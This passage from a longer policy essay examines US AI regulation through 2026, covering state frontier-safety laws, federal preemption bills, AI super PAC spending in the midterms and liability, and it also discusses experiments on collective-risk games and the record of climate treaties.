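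New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the only one of the three laws to require outside audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.

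SB 53 fits poorly with Stigler's prediction about small rivals. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they fall on incumbents rather than start-ups. Large developers can afford these duties, but it would be odd for them to seek a law that exempts their smaller competitors.

### Presidential orders and the failed moratorium

The federal government made its own promise of oversight in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to tell it about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He had never supported it, and his party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal it, so a company deciding in the summer of 2024 whether to hire staff for the reporting duties could see that those duties might end in January.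 The government's AI Safety Institute survived, but under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and with less emphasis on safety.

The new majority in Congress then tried to override state AI laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the proposal out of its annual defence bill.

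In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, as the privacy group EPIC has argued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The threat does not seem to have deterred many legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later.

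Colorado is the main exception. In 2024 it passed a law banning "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that unlawfully disfavour certain groups, but later postponed the law's start date. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the law by July 2026, when the administration singled it out in a proposal against state AI rules. The law covered the many businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, so far more companies had reason to oppose it than had reason to oppose SB 53.

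### What the money bought

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta reported about $24 million, though it lobbies on much besides AI. Money also went into elections through super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

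Most of this money came from two networks. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

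The table shows some of the contests in which AI groups spent the most. The results are from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
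| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
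| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |

Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was the clearest target. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat was not clearly a win for the industry. Bores said that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

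After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

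Spending on safe seats can produce an impressive record without changing who wins. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose methods the AI groups copied, claimed a success rate of about 92%. In her longer post-mortem, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White found that the candidates it backed won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The crypto industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won. Callander had used this industry to show how a growing business becomes too strong to regulate, so its losses count against his argument, at least as it applies to elections.

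Even so, the midterms do not refute capture theory. Democrats won both chambers, so Republican candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Callander warned about a united industry, but the AI industry was divided, with Anthropic's money on one side and that of OpenAI's president on the other. Spending can also influence legislation without winning a seat, if legislators who saw $8 million spent on one primary decide to avoid the subject of AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Fear of the super PACs might explain some of that delay, but Congress moves slowly on most legislation.

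### Are AI's costs really diffuse?

Polls show broad support for AI rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But people give up nothing by supporting rules in a poll, and few seem to have chosen a candidate on this basis. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

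Data centres were different because their costs are concentrated and immediate. Someone who lives beside one may face noise and a higher electricity bill this year, and has neighbours with the same complaint. Anger about data centres helped Democrats in several important midterm races, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the night of the midterms, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports.

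Several other harms from AI are concentrated. Musicians and actors can lose work to copies of their own voices, and Tennessee passed a law against such copies in 2024 with support from Nashville's music industry. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths testified to a Senate committee in September 2025. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to block that law on free-speech grounds. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to object. xAI has appealed.

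Much of the harm AI does now is therefore concentrated rather than diffuse. The harms that most concern advocates of restraint, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI systems, can still fairly be described as diffuse, and there are no bereaved parents to testify about them yet.

People with concentrated complaints about AI have nevertheless protected laws against its diffuse risks, mostly by accident. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing nearly every kind of AI law, so it threatened children's advocates, musicians, consumer groups and state officials. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and Nashville's artists, helped defeat it. If the moratorium had covered only laws about catastrophic risk, many of these opponents would have had little reason to fight it.

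The federal proposals of 2026 have largely taken that narrower form. They would leave child-safety laws alone and override state laws on the most severe risks. This may well be good drafting, because Congress has more reason to set one national rule for bioweapons than for school chatbots. But it also leaves the defense of state laws on severe risks to the public at large, whose interest in them is diffuse.

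### The federal bargain

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required twice-yearly audits of frontier developers and preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan acknowledged in a fact sheet (2026) that the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking AI images. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected almost immediately. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger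 federal powers.

In July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that rise with a developer's size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when deploying it. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation that the government licenses.

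If such an organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. At that rate, fines for a single violation would take 200 days to match a company's $2 billion loss from halting, although wilful violations would also be crimes.

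In return, states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the summary, this clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, although the June draft had protected them from retaliation.

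OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which states test rules and Congress then adopts the best of them nationally. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. A later Congress could therefore underfund CAISI and make the requirement ineffective without repealing it.

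Anthropic seemed to want more. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its June proposal included a government power to block risky models and a system for assigning evaluators so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Anthropic wanted Congress to preempt state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that preemption "should be surgical".

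On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains the main complaints. The bill would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry".

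Involving a court has some merit, since an administration could use a power to block models against a company it disliked. But under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops first and the developer argues its case afterwards, at a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could keep running until the government won in court, and the government could go to court only over dangers that were already imminent. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

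Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took the opposite view of state laws. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents their SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". The act would impose penalties, create an emergency power over dangerous models, and let states go further. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, so resistance to preemption is not confined to Democrats. As of November, the three had published only an outline.

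| Proposal | Can the government block a model? | State laws on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | No | Preempted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary | Preempted on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Only if a court agrees | Preempted on much the same subjects, with a rewrite promised |
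| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Yes, in an emergency | Kept, and states may go further |

### The quarrel over preemption

The sponsors argue for preemption because fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would protect the public from catastrophe without undermining innovation. OpenAI adds that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise needed to judge the gravest risks. Both arguments are reasonable, and a model that escapes its developer would not be confined to one state. But the patchwork of state laws is still small. The three laws are similar enough that the June draft borrowed from all of them, so a developer that complies with one has already done much of the work for the others.

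Amodei's essay of 30 November moved Anthropic closer to the SAFE AI Act. In it Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law:

- developers assess the risks of their models
- they test the models and submit to audits
- outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's
- a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement
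- the law paces the frontier as a whole.

The first three mostly make risks visible, and Anthropic already does versions of all of them. The last two would restrain development and cost far more. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days belongs in the same category as the speed limit. Stigler might suspect a market leader of proposing such a limit to keep its rivals behind. That suspicion would be weaker if the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own trial, because it would then fall mainly on the leading company.

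Amodei now says that a federal law should primarily set a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept preemption of state laws on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels but not on frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the reverse, keeping states' power over how people use AI and removing much of their power over how companies build it. Mowshowitz's division makes more sense if the main worry is that Washington will do too little about catastrophe, and the sponsors' does if the main worry is that one state will regulate badly for everybody.

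### Liability as a cost in the present

Tort liability is the ordinary duty to compensate people one harms through carelessness. It matters to the commitment problem because it can turn a later harm into a present cost. If investors and insurers expect a release to lead to lawsuits, they will charge the company for that risk now, even if no legislature has acted.

Liability works less well as harms get larger. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a release with a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $0.5 billion. If a precaution that removed the risk cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile for society, but the company would save money by skipping it. The same company could pay for a $100 million harm in full, so liability would give it the right incentive,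 provided that the victims could prove their case. Liability is therefore a weaker deterrent against the catastrophes that the frontier bills address than against the visible harms that people already organise around.

Amodei accepts this limit and wants regulation in addition to liability. He says complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. OpenAI's blueprint likewise opposes "blanket safe harbors", which would exempt companies from liability if they followed the rules, though the word "blanket" leaves room for partial ones. Even a partial safe harbour would matter a good deal if the rules were weak, because a company could meet a low standard and ignore the remaining harm.

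### Which provisions would be hard to undo

Executive orders are the easiest AI rules to undo. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Removing a state law takes another vote, but Colorado still repealed its law, and the industry has asked Congress to override the others.

Federal safety duties would in principle be more durable, but they depend on officials who want to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise the thresholds for coverage by regulation, so a hostile administration could try to release developers from the law without going to Congress. Only the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders, and a Secretary who disliked them could issue none. The bill has one good safeguard, which is that state attorneys general who opted in could seek the daily fines themselves.

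Preemption does not depend on the administration's cooperation, because once it is law, any developer can raise it in court against a state. Reversing it would take a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A bargain that trades state laws for federal duties therefore gives the industry something more durable than the duties it accepts. An expiry date on preemption would reduce this imbalance, because the industry would have to win another vote to keep it. The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, but two of its main sections on frontier developers would have expired on the same schedule.

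Liability is also hard to remove, because it already exists and Congress would have to act to weaken it. Lawyers and injured people would resist. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers might similarly defend that law, since repeal would put them out of business. But the developers they assess would pay them, and the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

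## Experiments with delayed and shared losses

Lobbying, delay, scientific doubt and distrust between rivals all affected the political fights over AI rules, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. Experimenters can vary them one at a time. In their experiments, groups of volunteers have played games for real money in which everybody loses unless enough people make a sacrifice. Most of these games concern climate change, but as with restraining AI, the sacrifice is private and the loss is shared.

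### Paying to avoid a probable loss

Later experiments followed the design that Manfred Milinski and colleagues used in "The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change" (2008). They gave €40 to each student in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund and then saw what the others had given. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, known to the players from the start, that all six would lose their remaining money. Ten groups played at each risk level. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

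The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to pay. A player who gives a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20, while a player in a group that gives nothing has a 90% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €36 on average. At a 50% risk, both choices are worth €20. At 90%, giving nothing is worth only €4, so players in the five groups that failed would have kept more on average by meeting the target. Most of those groups missed it narrowly. Any combination of payments that adds up to €120 meets the target, so each player can hope that somebody else will pay the last few euros.

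In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested whether smaller losses along the way would help groups reach the final target. Their 540 participants, students at the University of Nottingham, played the 90% version of the game with pounds instead of euros. Thirty groups played it unchanged. In another thirty, each member lost £1 whenever the group was behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the last thirty, the losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and then £16. Players gave more just before each of these deadlines and less just after, and the groups facing extra losses reached the final target no more often than the others.

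The experiment does not fully support the claim in Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) that about 40% of players in this and other studies are free riders of a fixed type who cannot be disciplined. Milinski and Innocenti counted anyone who gave less than £20 in total as an "extortioner", which would include a player who gave £18. The losses also fell equally on the whole group, so no free rider faced an individual penalty. The result is better evidence against relying on early disasters to produce lasting restraint, at least when the damage falls on careful and careless people alike.

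### Rewards that arrive late or go to other people

Players in the 2008 game protected their own money by helping the group reach its target, and they received it the same day. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) describes a 2013 experiment by Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and others that changed this. Six players again had €40 each and a target of €120. They kept their unspent money whatever happened, and each would get another €45 if the group met the target. If it missed, there was a 90% chance that they would lose this reward. Some groups would receive the reward the next day and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would instead spend it on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit people decades later.

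*Why We Don’t Care About Saving Our Grandchildren From Climate Change* (Walsh, 2013) reports that seven of the ten groups promised a reward the next day succeeded, while none of the 11 tree groups, whose reward would go to future people, did. The best tree group raised €116. Delaying the reward by seven weeks had a weaker effect than giving it to future people.

The tree version changed both when the benefit arrived and who received it. A player in a next-day group finishes with €65 if everyone pays a fair share, and with about €44.50 on average if nobody pays. In a tree group, the player finishes with €20 if everyone pays a fair share and €40 if nobody pays. Players in tree groups get none of the benefit however long they wait, so the failures are weak evidence of present bias. They look more like people passing a cost to a later generation, and a device that helps someone keep a promise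 to their future self would not obviously fix that.

Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 people at the University of Western Australia (*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, 2020). Nine of ten next-day groups reached the target, compared with two of ten tree groups. Another ten tree groups read three short texts during the game, about their own mortality, the helplessness of future people and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War, and seven of these groups reached the target.

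That is a large effect for about 750 words of persuasion. But with only ten groups in each condition, its true size is uncertain, and some players may have given more because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. In a political campaign, the other side would also send messages.

A personal stake in the future may help too. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, found that people preserved a shared resource more often when they had a 50% chance of inheriting it themselves. The effect vanished when participants heard recordings of people chatting, which the researchers think made the group seem larger and a personal benefit less likely. People who expect dangerous AI within their own lifetimes have a similar personal stake.

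### Why an unknown threshold restores free riding

"Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty" (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) compared a known danger threshold with an uncertain one. Players in groups of ten each received €11 to spend on chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. Players also held €20 each, and would lose €15 of it if the group bought too few chips. In all of the games, they knew that 120 chips would be enough. Before the single round of play, they proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

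In one version, the group needed 150 chips. In another, it needed some number between 100 and 200, with each number equally likely, and the players learned the number only after buying their chips.

Suppose each player plans to buy 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, for €6. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, no player wants to drop an expensive one, because doing so saves €1 but loses €0.05 of the shared return and the whole €15. Each player finishes with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody buys anything. Buying nothing is also stable, because no player can reach 150 alone, so the players face a coordination problem.

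When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, withholding one of those 150 chips raises the chance of the loss by only about one percentage point. The player who withholds it saves €1 and loses €0.20 on average, €0.15 from the added risk and €0.05 from the smaller shared return. The group would still gain from the chip, which is worth €0.20 to each of ten people, or €2 in all. But each player does better by leaving it to others to contribute, so free riding returns.

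By the same calculation, if the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth about 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That exceeds its price of €1 only if *w* is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in a 2014 follow-up, with ten groups for each. The success rates below are from *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025).

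| Chips needed | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Some groups began to succeed again in the one uncertain case where a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. Barrett and Dannenberg had found in 2012 that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not cause the same collapse in cooperation. Players can apparently cooperate without knowing how bad a disaster would be, as long as they know the threshold that triggers it.

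When players in these experiments knew the threshold, they generally proposed, pledged and paid similar amounts. When the threshold was uncertain, they tended to pledge less than they had proposed for the group, and then paid less than they had pledged.

In reality, scientists may locate a danger gradually as it approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore ran a new experiment with 240 people in groups of six, who played ten rounds with $40 each. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, its members would lose 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to between $84 and $156, and others to between $108 and $132.

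Nine of the ten groups with full knowledge raised at least $120, compared with three of the ten left uncertain. Four of ten did so with the vaguer warning and seven of ten with the more precise one. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could still be chance, although groups that received the precise warning clearly paid more in the second half of the game. Only two of them raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe, which would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

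### Votes that bind everyone

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues looked for a rule that would protect future people even if some people living now were selfish. They recruited Americans online and paid them $0.50 each plus a bonus of up to $1. Each group of five formed a "generation" with a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another, and the researchers started 20 pools under each rule.

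When players decided individually, 68% took ten units or fewer, which was a fair share. Yet of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still full, and none survived to the fourth generation. The researchers then had other groups vote. Each of the five members proposed an amount, and all of them received the median proposal. All 20 of these groups' pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

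Suppose three members want 10 units each and two want 20. If each takes what they want, they take 70 in total and destroy the pool. If they vote, each receives the median of 10, so they take 50 in total and the pool refills. If each player independently has a 68% chance of showing restraint, all five will do so about 15% of the time, but at least three will do so about 81% of the time.

Voting also led more people to propose restraint. The share who proposed ten units or fewer rose to 88%, which by the same calculation gives a restrained majority about 99% of the time. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to the many people who will hold back if others do but do not want to be exploited. A vote that applies to everyone removes the fear of being exploited, at least by other members of the group.

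Another rule bound three members to a vote among themselves and let the other two take whatever they liked. Counting all the generations that followed, groups sustained the pool 32% of the time under this rule, compared with 6% when nobody voted and 100% when everybody did. If both unbound players take 20 units, the three voters can save the pool only by limiting themselves to three units each. Some of the success under full voting was luck. In simulations that reshuffled the players' actual decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations with full voting and 1.5% with partial voting. But full voting still worked most of the time when the researchers made restraint more expensive or a next generation less likely.

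Median voting is weaker here than in an ordinary collective action problem. If restraint benefits the voters themselves, even a selfish person will vote for it, because the vote restrains everyone else too. In Hauser's game the benefit goes to later groups, so a selfish person does best by proposing 20. Median voting worked because most players already cared about the people who came next. Giving those people a representative may strengthen that concern. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an earlier experiment in which groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member was assigned to represent future generations.

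The vote is also a limited commitment device, because it binds the members of one generation to each other but leaves the next generation free to vote to exhaust the resource. Players could count on their successors having the same voting rule only because the experimenters fixed it, and no real legislature can fix the rule for its successors.

But distrust among people alive at the same time may be the greater obstacle. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game with a pool of 60 units, which refilled if a generation took no more than 30. When one person decided for a whole generation, 97.8% of first-generation players kept within the limit, but when three people decided at once without talking, only 69.9% kept to their share. Taking only a fair share cost a player up to €4.50 in either version, so the cost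 of restraint doesn't explain the difference.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who care about the future still take too much if they expect others to do so. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask players what they expected others to do. They also recruited players at public science events in Montpellier, where visitors were probably more environmentally minded than average. AI executives who sincerely worry about future harm could similarly continue development because they fear being the only ones to stop.

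### How far the results apply to AI

The experiments on uncertain thresholds bear most directly on AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability a model would become catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic found even its own narrower thresholds ambiguous. If the danger could begin anywhere in a wide range, each advance adds a little to everyone's risk, while most of the profit goes to one developer. That developer is much like a player deciding whether to buy a €1 chip. Better tests might change this, but the experiments suggest they would have to narrow the range a great deal.

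Governments could instead set a clear limit, for example on the computing power used to train a model. But this would not give developers the incentive that a known threshold gives players in the laboratory, where missing the target automatically brings the loss. A developer that crossed a limit chosen for caution might suffer no harm, so the limit would need verification and penalties to have a similar effect.

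AI may also pose a harder problem in one respect than the climate games, where generous players can make up for a free rider. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the others could not make up for it by being more careful. Rules that left out even one capable developer might then fail, much as partial voting did.

The players risked at most a few dozen euros, and many were students. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people behave about as generously online for $1 as they do in laboratories for ten times as much, but this is weak evidence about decisions worth billions. The players also couldn't lobby to change the rules, pay for advertisements claiming that the danger was remote, or use the money they kept to gain power over the others, as a company or state might by pulling ahead in AI. These pressures would probably lead to less restraint than in the laboratory.

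Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Most of the players were anonymous, could not punish each other and would never meet again, and Jacquet thought reputation or punishment would probably have made her groups more cooperative. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects, although this did not sway the committed free riders. The heads of the leading AI companies know each other, deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals do, so the failure rates of anonymous students are a poor predictor of how often they would fail.

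## Climate treaties: Kyoto, Montreal and Paris

Players in the climate games had to stay until the last round, but a country can decline to join a climate treaty or leave it later, and no world government can stop it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others do, without an outside enforcer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 dealt with this constraint in very different ways, and only Montreal clearly solved the problem it addressed.

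### Why so few countries would join

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource being protected. A simplified version of his model has ten identical countries. Each can pay 2.5 to cut its emissions, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that acts alone pays 2.5 for a benefit of 1, so none does. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

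Countries first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. If all *k* members cut emissions, each gains *k* − 2.5, so they cut only if there are at least three of them.

| Members | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | A member's gain if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, because cutting would not pay | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
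| 10 | 7.5 | No outsiders | 9 |

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the two standard tests of whether a treaty is stable. No member should gain by leaving (internal stability), and no outsider should gain by joining (external stability). A group of three passes both. If one member leaves, the other two stop cutting emissions, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to nothing. If an outsider joins, its gain falls from 3 to 1.5. A group of four fails because the other three keep cutting emissions when one member leaves, so the leaver gets 3 instead of 1.5. Every larger group fails for the same reason. The ten countries could have gained 75 in total, but the stable treaty gives them 22.5, of which 21 goes to the seven outsiders.

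A treaty that lapses if anyone leaves would not solve this problem, because the threat is not credible. If countries believed it, each would compare 7.5 with nothing and stay. But if one left, the other nine would each gain 6.5 by carrying on and nothing by giving up. Barrett also tried a version in which countries deal with each other indefinitely and can punish a defector by suspending their own cuts. Since that hurts the punishers too, he let the countries renegotiate, and the results were about as discouraging.

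The model also gives a reason to doubt that a treaty with many members achieves much. If a cut cost 8.5 instead of 2.5, cutting would be worthwhile only with at least nine members, and the stable treaty would include nine of the ten countries. But full cooperation would then bring each country only 1.5. Real countries differ in their benefits and costs, which can make larger groups stable, though one study reviewed in the 2026 paper found that the extra members tend to contribute little.

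### Kyoto's self-inflicted penalty

Climate targets without enforcement had already failed by the time Kyoto took effect. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that emissions had risen 32% by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target on their own, but none did.

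The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average over the years 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. Russia and its former allies, whose industries had collapsed, received limits well above what they were emitting and could sell the difference. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, partly because of leakage, in which factories move to countries without limits and pollute there instead. Canada and Japan then worried about leakage to the United States, and ratified only after winning generous credit for their forests, which reduced the emissions cuts they had to make.

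Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to make up for it by cutting an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so an offender could hold out for a looser one that cancelled the penalty. It could also miss the next target and carry the penalty forward. The penalty was also not legally binding, because that would have required an amendment that the parties never adopted.

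Under Kyoto, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30% above that target. In December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, in the last month of the first commitment period.

Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against it. The European Union drew up retaliatory tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed in the next election, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The WTO's rules work because the injured party imposes the punishment, which mainly harms the offender. No member of Kyoto could punish another in this way. Members could suspend a country's right to trade emission permits, but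 that would have changed the price of permits and hurt some members that had complied.

The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets for 2008 to 2012, though some did so by buying permits or credits from abroad, and the 2008 recession helped. Their record suggests that most governments dislike breaking a treaty outright, at least when compliance costs little and they can leave if it becomes expensive.

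### How Montreal kept countries in

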